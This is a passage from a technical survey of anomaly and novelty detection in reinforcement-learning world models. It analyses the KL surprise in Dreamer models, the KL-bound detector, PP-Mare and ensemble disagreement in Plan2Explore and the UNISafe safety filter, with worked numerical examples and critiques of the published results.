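Results from curiosity research look more favourable than the television example. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) used the KL from posterior to prior as a curiosity reward and found it resilient to noise. They explain this by writing the KL as the cross-entropy between posterior and prior minus the entropy of the posterior. The cross-entropy behaves like surprisal, and subtracting the entropy lowers the reward where the state remains uncertain after the observation.

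They tested this on Mountain Car, a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share the agent visited. The two noisy versions added a random number and an extra action that draws a new one, like a remote control changing the channel on a television. The car freezes while the agent uses this action in one version and keeps moving without power in the other.

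| Curiosity reward | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent KL | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Feature prediction error (Pathak and colleagues) | 92% | 29% | 17% |
| Parameter information gain (*VIME*) | 90% | 69% | 84% |

In a second test, the model learned artificial transitions between images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to a 1, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. By the end of training, the latent KL was about the same for both types of transition, but feature prediction error remained higher for the random one.

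The entropy argument does not explain these results by itself. After the agent has seen the new number or digit, little about it remains uncertain, so the posterior has hardly any entropy to subtract. A more plausible explanation for Mountain Car is that the latent code never included the noise. The random number is uniform between −1 and 1. If the loss counts half the squared reconstruction error, as in a Gaussian decoder with unit variance, leaving the number out adds only a sixth of a nat to the loss on average, which is less than the KL term would add if the code stored it.

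The digit test is harder to interpret. If the code records which of eight equally likely digits appeared, the digit's identity alone must add ln 8, or 2.1 nats, to the KL divergence. Either the code omitted the digit's identity, or this contribution was small next to that of the handwriting details that vary in both types of transition.

For a detector, this resilience has the same drawback as with inverse dynamics features, because a fault in anything the code leaves out causes no surprise. A reward that keeps an agent exploring may also be too noisy for an alarm that needs a low false-alarm rate.

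### How training shapes the signal

The Dreamer papers adjust the KL term in several ways to stabilize learning. Each change also affects what a given KL value means, although none was intended for detection.

Training can reduce the KL in two ways. The prior can become a better prediction of the posterior, or the posterior can move towards the prior by taking less information from the image. Early in training the prior is poor, so pulling the posterior towards it does harm. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DreamerV2, therefore uses KL balancing, which computes the KL twice. One copy trains only the prior and has a weight of 0.8, while the other trains only the posterior and has a weight of 0.2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) keeps this split for DreamerV3 but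 uses weights of 1 and 0.1. Both copies have the same value, so a detector needs to compute only one.

KL balancing changes which events the code records, and so which ones can cause surprise. DreamerV2's decoder is a Gaussian with unit variance, so its reconstruction loss is half the squared pixel error plus a constant. Suppose a ball of four bright pixels appears at random in one of 16 places on a black screen, where black pixels have value 0 and bright pixels have value 1. Recording the ball's position takes ln 16, or 2.8 nats. If the code omits the position, the decoder does best by drawing a faint ball in all 16 places, which adds 1.9 nats to the reconstruction loss.

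If the KL has full weight in the encoder's loss, leaving the ball out of the latent state gives a lower loss, and the ball's appearance causes no KL surprise. With a weight of 0.2, recording the ball's position adds only 0.55 to the loss, so training favors recording it, and each appearance produces a KL surprise of 2.8 nats.

DreamerV2 also multiplies the whole KL loss by 0.1 for Atari games and by 1 for continuous control, so even within one algorithm, training penalizes the KL divergence more heavily on some tasks than on others. The DreamerV3 paper explains that games with static backgrounds, where single pixels may matter, need a weak KL term, while complex 3D scenes need a stronger one to discard irrelevant detail.

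DreamerV3 avoids this tuning by combining the small weight on the posterior with free bits, a technique that replaces each KL loss with max(1, KL). This switches off the loss when the KL is below 1 nat, so the model can take up to 1 nat of information from each image without a penalty, and training concentrates on reconstruction.

The training loss is 1 for every KL below 1 nat, so training does not push the KL on normal data all the way to zero. Suppose a door is always shut in some situation, but the prior gives "shut" a probability of only 0.4. If the prior matches the posterior on everything else, the KL is 0.92 nats, and the loss does nothing to correct the error. Normal scores can therefore vary anywhere between 0 and 1 nat, and a change that adds a few tenths of a nat will be hard to detect. The detector should also use the KL itself, not the logged training loss.

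**Uniform mixing.** In earlier experiments, Hafner and colleagues occasionally saw sudden spikes in the KL losses. A discrete prior can cause such a spike by giving almost no probability to a value that then occurs. DreamerV3 mixes 99% network output with 1% uniform distribution in both the prior and the posterior, so neither can become completely certain.

Mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the network's probabilities puts an upper limit on the surprise. For a variable with 32 values, no value can have a probability below 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. The largest KL for that variable is about 8 nats, and for 32 such variables it is about 255. Without the mixing, an event to which the network assigns a one-in-a-billion probability would score more than 20 nats in a single variable. The limit makes the signal steadier, but it also gives very improbable and practically impossible events similar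 scores. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library offers the mixing as an option, so two Dreamer implementations may have different upper limits.

In complete posterior collapse, the encoder ignores the images and the posterior always equals the prior. The KL is then zero for every image, normal or not, just as the prediction error of a collapsed JEPA is zero. A low KL during training can therefore mean either that the model predicts very well or that its latent state takes no information from the current image. Reconstructions help to distinguish the two, because a decoder that receives no information from the current image can't draw anything that the history didn't already determine.

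Free bits and KL balancing both help prevent posterior collapse. Free bits removes the penalty on the first nat of KL divergence, and KL balancing weakens the pull of the posterior toward the prior. Collapse can also be partial, so the latent code may track a large moving object but omit a four-pixel ball.

### The blind spot

KL surprise can also stay low on unfamiliar images when the model has not collapsed. The encoder learned to map images to codes only on training images, and no term in the training loss determines its output for an image unlike them. KL surprise is high only if that output differs from the prior, which isn't guaranteed.

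Suppose smoke fills the camera's view as the agent opens a door, and the prior gives "open" a probability of 0.99. The score depends on how the encoder handles the smoke:

| Posterior for "open" | KL surprise (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (certain of "shut") | 4.5 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 1.6 |
| 0.98 (follows the prior) | 0.004 |

The smoke is equally unfamiliar in each case, but the score depends on how the encoder responds to it. An encoder that produces an arbitrary but confident code triggers the alarm, though for the wrong reason. An encoder that spreads probability over many codes arguably handles the smoke best, yet its score is much lower. If the encoder's output follows the prior, the score is indistinguishable from that of a perfectly predicted step.

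The posterior could plausibly follow the prior even when the image is novel. The encoder receives the history h_t along with the image, and the network can compute the prior from h_t alone. The KL loss also trains the posterior to stay close to the prior. The DreamerV2 paper (Hafner et al.) says this regularisation "increases robustness to novel inputs". That robustness helps a policy keep acting sensibly through a moment of smoke, but a detector needs novel inputs to raise the KL divergence.

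The failure can also persist. The code z_t feeds into the next history, h_{t+1}, so a posterior that copies the prior leads to another prediction based on the expected scene. If this continues, the model is in effect generating an imagined rollout while real images arrive. Berger and colleagues found that imagined rollouts from unfamiliar starting states can drift back towards latent regions that the training data cover well, even as the real environment does something else. They call the plots showing this drift qualitative observations, and the experiment doesn't test the encoder because the rollouts received no images. Still, it suggests that the latent states of an RSSM with an unresponsive encoder could stay in familiar regions and produce a low KL throughout.

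The reconstruction term, the other half of the ELBO, offers a partial remedy. If the code describes an open door and the camera shows smoke, the decoder draws the door, and the pixel error is large. Zollicoffer and colleagues show reconstructions that deviate from the real screen in a MiniGrid world with new lava, a version of the Atari game Freeway with invisible cars, and a simulated humanoid with added noise. Monitoring the reconstruction loss alongside the KL would catch cases like these, but it requires running the decoder and brings back the weaknesses of pixel error, including its sensitivity to a passing cloud and the little weight it gives to small objects.

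## The KL bound, a detector with no tuned threshold

A detector that uses KL surprise needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to setting this threshold by hand, because tuning it requires some idea of how large the coming changes will be, and they define novelties as changes that nobody could anticipate. Their detector, the KL bound, computes a new threshold from the world model at every step.

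The objection is somewhat too strong, because a designer can set a threshold from normal data alone. Haider and colleagues did this by using the largest error on held-out normal episodes as the threshold. Their rule worked well on CartPole but badly on HalfCheetah, so a threshold that adapts to the situation would still be useful.

### The inequality

The bound relies on what the model predicts when it has no memory. Let h_0 be an empty history. With h_0 in place of h_t, the RSSM produces p(z_t | h_0), its guess with neither a history nor an image, and p(z_t | h_0, x_t), its guess from the image alone. The detector treats a step as normal as long as

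KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] ≤ KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_0)] − KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_0, x_t)]

The left side is the KL surprise, and the right side is the limit, which has a simpler form. We write q for the full posterior, p(z_t | h_t, x_t).

1. Both KL terms on the right are averages over codes from q. They equal E_q[ln q − ln p(z_t | h_0)] and E_q[ln q − ln p(z_t | h_0, x_t)].
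2. Subtracting the second from the first cancels ln q.
3. What remains is E_q[ln (p(z_t | h_0, x_t) / p(z_t | h_0))].

The right side is the expected log ratio between the model's prediction from the image alone and its prediction with no input. It measures, in nats, how much the image helps identify the model's final code. The left side measures how much the same image changes a prediction made with memory of the past. An alarm therefore means that the image changed the prediction made with memory by more than it would have helped a model without memory.

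The right side is negative when the image alone points away from the final code. The surprise is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the detector then raises an alarm however small the surprise is. When the right side is positive, Zollicoffer and colleagues interpret the inequality as a dropout test, which checks how well the model copes when part of its input is missing. Moving the subtracted term to the left shows why. To satisfy the inequality, the posterior's divergence from the prediction without the image plus its divergence from the prediction without the history must not exceed its divergence from the prediction without either.

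The detector needs little extra computation. The distribution p(z_t | h_0) is the same at every step, so a program can calculate it once. The image-only distribution needs one more pass through the network that outputs the posterior.

### A normal step and a flagged one

The following numbers are invented. Suppose one variable of the code records whether a door is open, and the agent has just used the right key. In training, the door was open in 30% of frames.

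| | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "open": full posterior | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "open": history only | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "open": neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "open": image only | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Left side: KL surprise (nats) | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| Right side (nats) | 1.14 − 0.01 = 1.13 | 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30 |
| Alarm | no | yes |

The limit is lower for the shut door because shut doors were common in training. A model without a memory would already give one a fairly high probability, so the image adds little information. By the same logic, a code that was rare in training gets a high limit, which is odd for a novelty detector.

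The bound can also catch a case that KL surprise misses. In the earlier smoke example, an encoder that followed the prior gave "open" a probability of 0.98, and the KL surprise was only 0.004 nats. Suppose the encoder, without a history, reads the smoke as a shut door and gives "open" a probability of only 0.10. The right side is then −1.07, so the detector raises an alarm. The alarm depends on the history-free encoder disagreeing with the full one, and the training loss doesn't ensure this.

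### What the derivation proves

Zollicoffer and colleagues state a theoretical guarantee for the inequality, assuming that training has reduced the KL surprise to zero and that the model's distributions match the true ones. The left side is then zero, so the inequality holds as long as the right side is not negative. Their proof concludes that this is true whenever the expected log ratio is at least zero, which only restates the condition.

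For a correct model, the right side can't be negative on average. If the model treats an empty history as no information, its average over all normal frames is the mutual information between image and code, which is never negative. But a detector judges single frames, and a misleading normal image can make the right side negative even for a perfect model.

The assumption of zero surprise is demanding because it requires that the image add no information beyond what the model's history already provides. This excludes any randomness that the code records. For the door that jammed one time in ten during training, each jam gives a KL surprise of 2.3 nats. If the image alone shows clearly that the door is shut, the right side is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, so this variable alone would set off an alarm at every ordinary jam.

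In general, when the image alone determines the code, the bound is violated exactly when the actual outcome is less likely given the history than it is without any history. In this example, "shut" had a probability of 0.1 given the history and 0.7 without it. For the television with 16 equally likely channels, if the set is always in view, each channel has a probability of 1/16 with or without a history. Both sides of the bound therefore equal 2.8 nats, and a channel switch causes no alarm. A fixed threshold below 2.8 nats would have caused a false alarm.

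The argument that the right side is positive has another gap. The proof goes from "the right side is at least zero" to "the right side is at least ε", where ε is the KL surprise that remains after training. This doesn't follow, because if the image contributes 0.1 nats and ε is 0.5 nats, the right side is above zero but below ε.

None of these steps involves a novelty, so even a perfect guarantee for normal frames would show only that the detector raises no alarm in a normal world. A changed world might not always break the inequality, because both sides are sums over the 32 variables of the code. In the invented example, the shut door exceeds its own limit by 4.2 nats. Suppose each of the other 31 variables records something visible and predictable, such as the position of a wall, and adds 0.5 nats to the right side and nothing to the left. Together they raise the limit by 15.5 nats, and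 the shut door no longer sets off the alarm. In a large familiar scene, this summing would suppress the false alarms from ordinary jams, but it would also make the detector less sensitive to local changes.

Zollicoffer and colleagues call the bound "a useful approximation for detection, rather than a strict mathematical guarantee" because KL divergence is not a true distance. It doesn't obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the bound may fail for reasons unrelated to novelty. They suggest trying true distances, such as the Wasserstein distance. That change alone wouldn't guarantee the bound, because the bound compares the distances from the posterior to three other distributions, and the triangle inequality doesn't require the third distance to be at least the sum of the other two.

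The bound also needs a trained model. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' MiniGrid training run, the average surprise was at first above the limit, so the detector would have flagged everything. The model soon learned to predict the world, and the average surprise fell below the limit. Later the model relied more on its history, so the image alone no longer produced the same code as the image and history together, and the subtracted term grew. In the unchanged Atari games, the average limit stayed above the average surprise.

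### No threshold and no control

An operator can lower a tuned threshold to shorten the detection delay, which brings more false alarms, or raise it for the opposite effect. The KL bound has one operating point for each trained model, and the operator can't move it, so a laboratory that would accept a false alarm every hour has to use the same limit as a hospital that would accept one a year. Adding a constant to the right side of the bound would let the operator adjust it, but that constant would be a tuned threshold. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) went back to a fixed threshold for a later method that rejects corrupted camera images. They set it five standard deviations from the normal average of a reconstruction loss.

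### PP-Mare and the experiments

*Do World Models Already Have Built-In Anomaly Detection?*, a conference poster on the KL bound by Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, describes the task as detecting a novel transition as soon as the agent experiences it, with as few false positives as possible. They compare the bound with two detectors that need tuning. RIQN scores the distance between sampled predictions and the real observation. PP-Mare, their own detector, turns the prior and the posterior into images.

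1. The decoder draws an image from a code sampled from the prior, which shows what the model expected.
2. It draws another from a code sampled from the posterior, which shows what the model inferred after seeing the real image.
3. The score is the average absolute difference between the two drawings over all pixels, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold λ.

When the door fails to open, the first drawing shows an open door and the second a shut one. The same decoder makes both, so any detail it always leaves out adds nothing to the score. This is an advantage over comparing a prediction with the real image. But PP-Mare has the same blind spot as KL surprise, since if the encoder ignores smoke, both drawings show the same open door. Like any pixel error, it also gives small objects little weight. The best λ ranged from 0.5 on two Atari games to 7 on a walking robot,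 which shows how much tuning the method needs.

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents in normal environments until they performed close to optimally, then ran them in altered versions without further training. The tests covered 5 changes to MiniGrid's DoorKey task, 12 changes to four Atari games and 24 to four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics tasks. They collected 300 episodes from each altered environment, and the change occurred in every episode. They tested all three detectors on agents with the same policy. The group finished the KL bound and PP-Mare before choosing Atari and the Control Suite as test environments, which reduces the risk that the detectors were fitted to those environments.

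RIQN was trained on a million normal transitions, with settings tuned for each environment. The comparison may still put it at a disadvantage, because Danesh and Fern built RIQN for observations of 4 to 28 numbers and the agents here saw images. This was true even in the Control tasks, where most researchers use joint positions and speeds.

### False alarms

In unchanged environments, the KL bound's false-alarm rate was at or below 0.01 in every test. RIQN's rate averaged 0.31 on Atari and 0.28 on the Control tasks. It was 0.52 on DoorKey and peaked at 0.68 on the Control version of CartPole. PP-Mare's rate was nearly as low as the bound's, at 0.04 on the game Boxing, 0.03 on DoorKey and at most 0.01 on average in the other two domains. A tuned threshold on the world model's output can therefore also keep false alarms low, but the bound does so without tuning.

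A false alarm rate "at or below 0.01" covers a wide range. If the rate is per step, a false alarm within 300 steps is very likely at 0.01 but unlikely at 0.0001. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not specify whether the rate is per step or per episode, so we can't tell from this figure whether false alarms are rare enough for long operation.

### Detection across 41 changes

The AUROC scores evaluate KL surprise, the left side of the inequality, without the bound. Only the false-alarm rates and delays test the full detector. The table shows selected results, with delays given as the average number of steps.

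| Change | KL: AUROC | KL bound: delay | PP-Mare: AUROC | PP-Mare: delay | RIQN: AUROC | RIQN: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars invisible | ≥ 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys removed | ≥ 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 41.3 | 0.71 | 93.1 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.71 | 52.6 | 0.61 | 22.5 | 0.51 | 347.5 |
| Seaquest: gravity grows | 0.95 | 45.8 | 0.88 | 24.1 | 0.39 | 157.3 |
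| Walker: high friction | ≥ 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 13.6 |
| Walker: weak image noise | 0.57 | 17.6 | 0.41 | 50.9 | 0.88 | 2.7 |
| Quadruped: high joint damping | 0.51 | 112.9 | 0.42 | 52.9 | 0.49 | 103.0 |

KL surprise did best on large visual changes. Its AUROC was 0.99 or higher on 7 of the 12 Atari changes, and no competitor beat it on any of the 12. On DoorKey, it reached 0.94 when the door stayed shut, ahead of RIQN at 0.92 and PP-Mare at 0.78. It reached 0.99 when every movement command had the opposite effect. With lava near the goal, it scored only 0.73, the lowest of the three detectors, although the bound flagged the lava within 0.11 steps on average. The score may be low because the lava is surprising only when it first comes into view. After that it is part of the history, so later frames are easy to predict even though the world is still different.

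Changes in dynamics gave mixed results. Extra damping in the joints of the four-legged Quadruped left AUROC at about 0.51, no better than guessing, whether the damping was low or high. The other detectors did no better. But damping in CartPole gave 0.77 to 0.78, and more friction under Walker gave 0.96 to 0.99. KL surprise can evidently detect altered physics, but only if the next image changes enough to change the code, and the extra damping in Quadruped's joints may not have changed it enough.

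KL surprise lost most clearly to RIQN on weak image noise, where RIQN had the higher AUROC on all four bodies, by a wide margin on Walker. An encoder that filters out faint noise also removes the evidence that KL surprise depends on. With strong noise, the AUROC of KL surprise was higher, ranging from 0.91 to at least 0.99.

On CartPole, RIQN detected changes within 1.7 to 6.2 steps, compared with 2.9 to 51.9 for the bound. These short delays should be treated with some caution, because a detector that flags up to 68% of normal cases will soon raise an alarm whether or not anything has changed.

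The delays also show a drawback of a fixed operating point. On Seaquest, KL surprise separated growing gravity from normal play better than PP-Mare did, but PP-Mare raised its alarm in about half the time. The same happened with the disabled arm in Boxing and with a slightly enlarged head on the simulated humanoid, where the bound took 44 steps and PP-Mare 18. An operator who would accept a few more false alarms to detect changes sooner could lower λ, but the bound has no threshold to adjust. The pooling problem, in which the familiar parts of a scene raise the limit, could also explain these delays, though no experiment tested that.

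On Kangaroo, the results favour the bound more clearly. When the game switched to its hardest level, all three scores distinguished the change almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. The bound detected it immediately, while PP-Mare took 42.5 steps and RIQN took 94.2. However, Zollicoffer and colleagues did not report a comparison between the bound and an ordinary threshold on the same KL surprise, so the experiments do not isolate what the right side of the inequality contributes.

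Some of the near-zero delays may make the method look better than it is. Changes to limbs and friction began at step 1, and Zollicoffer and colleagues note that surprise tends to be high in the first few steps of any episode because the model starts from an arbitrary state. An early alarm could therefore come from either the change or the arbitrary start. The bound also has little history to use that early. At the first step the real history is also empty, so the two sides of the inequality are equal by construction.

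The bound was the fastest method. On the same hardware, it ran about 1,340 times as fast as RIQN on the Control tasks and 512 times as fast on Atari. RIQN scores every feature of the observation for every sample, so its computation grows with the size of the image. PP-Mare was 116 times as fast as RIQN on Control and 45 times as fast on Atari. It was slower than the bound because it has to generate two images.

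### Transformer and diffusion world models

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two world models without an RSSM, both on the Atari game Freeway. IRIS uses a transformer, which predicts the code for an image piece by piece and keeps earlier steps in a cache. They imitated an empty history by switching the cache off and a missing image by feeding in zeros. False alarms stayed at or below 0.01, but detection was worse than with DreamerV2:

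| Change to Freeway | DreamerV2: AUROC | DreamerV2: delay | IRIS: AUROC | IRIS: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars invisible | ≥ 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.77 | 8.4 |
| Cars recoloured | ≥ 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.88 | 2.8 |
| Cars frozen | 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.68 | 13.4 |

Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute the slower response to Freeway states that were rare in IRIS's training. The formula also differs for IRIS, where the first term on the right averages over the image-only distribution instead of the full posterior. The two terms then average over different distributions, so ln q no longer cancels and the right side is no longer the expected log ratio. The IRIS result is evidence for a related heuristic, and they leave improving it to future work.

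The diffusion model, DIAMOND, generates the next image directly and has no latent prior or posterior to compare, so the KL bound can't apply to it. The DIAMOND experiments used PP-Mare instead, comparing the model's predicted image with the next observation. AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, and the delay was at most 0.01 steps. These results support a pixel comparison with a threshold on one game with conspicuous changes, but they don't test the KL bound.

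### The fake goal and the meaning of "novel"

The fake-goal test uses a version of DoorKey in which the goal no longer works, and checks which transition sets off the alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues counted a transition as truly novel only if the agent interacted with the fake goal, a definition they call tentative. The KL bound had an accuracy of 0.49, PP-Mare 0.46 and RIQN 0.21.

The most common early alarm came instead from the door, where the agent's habit of moving left to right had caused the gap in coverage described earlier. Zollicoffer and colleagues suspect the detector reacted because there appeared to be nothing beyond the open doorway. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

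Both runs used the same detector formula and differed only in the world model's training data. Much of the apparent error at 0.49 therefore came from counting only changes in the world as "novel", and not views missing from the training data. Training from both sides made these two definitions of "novel" agree more closely.

That remedy is hard to apply in general because someone has to know which views the agent missed, and the method's premise is that nobody can anticipate novelties. Successful training can even make the problem worse. As the policy improves, the agent repeats the routes that earn the most reward, so the world model receives fewer examples of everything else. The detector may then report more ordinary states as new.

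## Ensemble disagreement

Ensemble disagreement measures how much several networks' predictions of the same next state differ. Unlike prediction error and KL surprise, it doesn't compare predictions with what the agent goes on to observe. The networks, together called an ensemble, start from different random weights and see the training data in different orders or in different random samples. On inputs similar to the training data, their predictions are close together because they have all fitted the same outcomes. On other inputs, training hasn't constrained them to agree, so their predictions usually spread out.

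### Measuring the spread

If each of K networks outputs a single prediction μ_k, the standard score is the variance of the predictions:

D(z_t, a_t) = Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Here μ̄ is the average prediction, a_t is the action under consideration, and z_t is the whole latent state, including the history. The formula does not include the next observation.

Suppose three networks predict how many metres a car will travel in the next step. On a road like those in training, they predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, with a variance of 0.01. On a surface absent from training, they predict 1, 2 and 3, with a variance of 1. Now suppose the familiar road has iced over, but the latent state doesn't record the ice. The networks again predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, but the car slides 3 metres. The variance is still 0.01, although the squared error of the average prediction is 1.

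Many ensembles predict a distribution instead, usually a Gaussian with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. The Jensen-Rényi divergence (JRD) then measures how much more spread out the networks' average distribution is than the individual ones:

JRD = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H, where H(p) = −ln ∫ p(z)² dz

H is a Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of spread. The first term includes both the randomness of the world and the disagreement between the networks. The second includes only the randomness that each network predicts, so the subtraction leaves the disagreement. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, chose order 2 because it gives an exact formula for Gaussians, which saves slow sampling. For one variable, if all the networks predict the same σ, the formula is

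JRD = −ln [ (1/K²) · Σ_i Σ_j exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)² / 4σ²) ]

The table gives both scores for the three networks in the car example.

| Predicted means | Predicted σ | Variance of the means | JRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.10 |

The variance doesn't depend on the predicted σ, whereas the JRD depends on the gaps between the means relative to σ, so a gap of 0.1 metres adds little to the score when σ is 1 metre. For K networks, the JRD can't exceed ln K, which is 1.10 for three networks and 1.61 for five. Once the distributions no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't raise the score. Berger and colleagues use a related measure, the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, which replaces the average distribution with a normalised geometric mean. For Gaussians, this mean is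 also a Gaussian, so the geometric divergence has an exact formula too.

### Plan2Explore

Disagreement entered latent world models through research on curiosity. An agent that earns its curiosity reward from prediction error receives it only after reaching the surprising state, by which time the state is less new. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, wanted an agent that could plan towards states it expected to be new. Their agent, Plan2Explore, repeats four steps:

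1. It trains an RSSM on the images it has collected so far.
2. Five small networks learn to predict the encoder's features of the next image from the current latent state and an action.
3. The RSSM generates imagined rollouts, and the variance of the five predictions at each imagined step is the reward.
4. A policy learns from these rollouts to seek high reward. The agent then follows the policy in the real environment and adds the new images to its data.

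Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from expected information gain, which is how much the next observation would reveal about the model's correct parameters. This gain equals the total uncertainty about the next features minus the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. The five networks all have the same fixed variance, so the subtracted term is constant and the gain is largest where their means lie far apart. The variance of these means is a convenient approximation of the gain.

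The agents explored simulated bodies from images alone, without any task reward. Sekar and colleagues then trained policies inside the resulting world models, and these policies almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received the reward throughout. Following disagreement evidently leads an agent to useful data. But a disagreement score can guide exploration without being accurate enough for an alarm, because an exploring agent loses little if the score is sometimes high in a familiar place.

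### What disagreement adds to surprise

The disagreement score doesn't depend on the observed outcome, so a program can compute it for an action before the agent takes it and for every step of an imagined rollout. A surprise score requires that observation, so it can flag a toppled tower only after the fall.

Disagreement also shrinks as data accumulate, even where the world is random. In the grid world with random pictures, more data can't remove the prediction error, but networks trained on squared error all converge on the same best prediction, so their disagreement approaches zero. The designer would no longer have to raise the threshold because of a familiar television.

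The fading takes time, however, because if each network estimates an average from n noisy outcomes of its own, the variance among the estimates is about σ²/n. If a car's travel on a familiar but erratic surface has σ = 5 metres and each network has learned from 100 examples, the variance is about 0.25. On an unfamiliar surface with little randomness, the networks might predict 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 metres, a variance of 0.04, so the familiar surface gets the higher score. The JRD reverses the order. It is about 0.003 for the erratic surface and, if σ is 0.1 on the unfamiliar surface, 0.69 there. Seo and colleagues prefer the JRD for this reason, but it works only if the networks' predicted σ is accurate.

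### The cost of ignoring the outcome

Disagreement measures whether the networks' input is familiar, not whether their predictions came true. In the shut-door example, the right key always opened the door in training, so every network predicts an open door. Disagreement for that step is therefore low, even though the door stays shut.

The score may rise one step later, when the latent state describes an agent that has used the right key and still faces a shut door. If this combination never occurred in training, the networks may disagree about what comes next. But they may also extrapolate to the same wrong answer, because they share a design and a training set. Haider and colleagues' CartPole result, where the variance of PEDM's samples did no better than chance, is consistent with this kind of shared error.

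### UNISafe

Seo and colleagues use disagreement to stop a robot before it enters an unfamiliar situation. Their system, UNISafe, is a safety filter, a program that checks each action another controller proposes and substitutes a safer one if necessary. It extends an earlier filter, LatentSafe, which works inside a Dreamer world model. In both, a classifier gives each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z_t), which is negative for a recognised failure. From imagined rollouts, the filter learns a value V, the lowest margin the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as it can:

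V(z_t) = min{ℓ(z_t), max_a V(z_{t+1})}

If the value of the predicted next state is below a small threshold, a fallback policy takes control.

LatentSafe fails when the world model imagines a harmless result for a dangerous action. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives towards a forbidden region that is missing from the training data. In the imagined rollout, the car jumps out of the region to a safe place. UNISafe therefore replaces the margin with

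min{ℓ(z_t), κ(ε − u_t)}

where u_t is the JRD of the transition that led to z_t, κ is a positive constant, and ε is a threshold that conformal prediction sets from held-out normal data. A transition with high disagreement now counts as a failure, whatever the classifier outputs. The score covers the latent state and action before the transition because the predicted state afterwards may look perfectly familiar, as it does when the car jumps.

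The ensemble is separate from the world model and learns from the latent states of a trained RSSM with frozen weights. It has five networks for the robot tasks and ten for the car. Seo and colleagues argue that several transition networks inside an RSSM would be hard to train because the latent states they have to predict keep changing. When they tried this with the car, 92.5% of test drives stayed safe, compared with 96.7% for the separate ensemble.

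The car moves at a constant speed and can only steer. In that experiment, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states it classified correctly, was 0.94. Using the variance instead of the JRD gave 0.93, so the choice of formula made little difference here. The threshold ε mattered more. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

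In a further experiment, Seo and colleagues added an obstacle and trained both filters on 1,000 expert drives that avoided it, plus a varying number of random drives, some of which hit it. Without random drives, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.84 and LatentSafe's was 0.50, no better than guessing. With 50 random drives, UNISafe scored 0.93 and LatentSafe 0.84. With 500 or more, both reached 0.97, so disagreement helped only when the training data had gaps near the obstacle.

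In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| UNISafe with JRD | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| UNISafe with variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

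The variance version had the fewest failures, but it overrode half of the robot's actions and often ran out of time. The JRD version overrode 38% and completed more attempts than any other. Its advantage over the variance version was larger here than with the car, perhaps because contact between blocks is more random than driving.

The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which the robot removes a block from a tower and places it on top. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down, this time with a filter in control of the final action. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. This is the strongest result for using disagreement as a warning before the robot acts. However, the replays measure only prevented collapses, so a filter that froze the arm would also have scored well. A person also operated the robot through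 the filter and could still do the careful tilting that the game requires.

UNISafe also halts the robot if even the fallback action has a JRD above ε, since the robot then has no familiar way to stay safe. In demonstrations, the score stayed below the threshold when the target block's colour changed, but images very different from the training data caused a halt. An ensemble can thus detect strange images if the encoder maps them to unfamiliar latent states.

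Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. They also acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong in a region that counts as familiar, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

### Imagined rollouts that return to familiar states

Scoring imagined futures by disagreement works only if disagreement stays high after the imagined future has become inaccurate. Berger and colleagues tested this in simulation on a cart with a pole, a two-legged cheetah, a hopper and a walker. For each one, they trained five agents with Gaussian codes and five with discrete codes, using different random seeds. Every agent had an ensemble of five networks.

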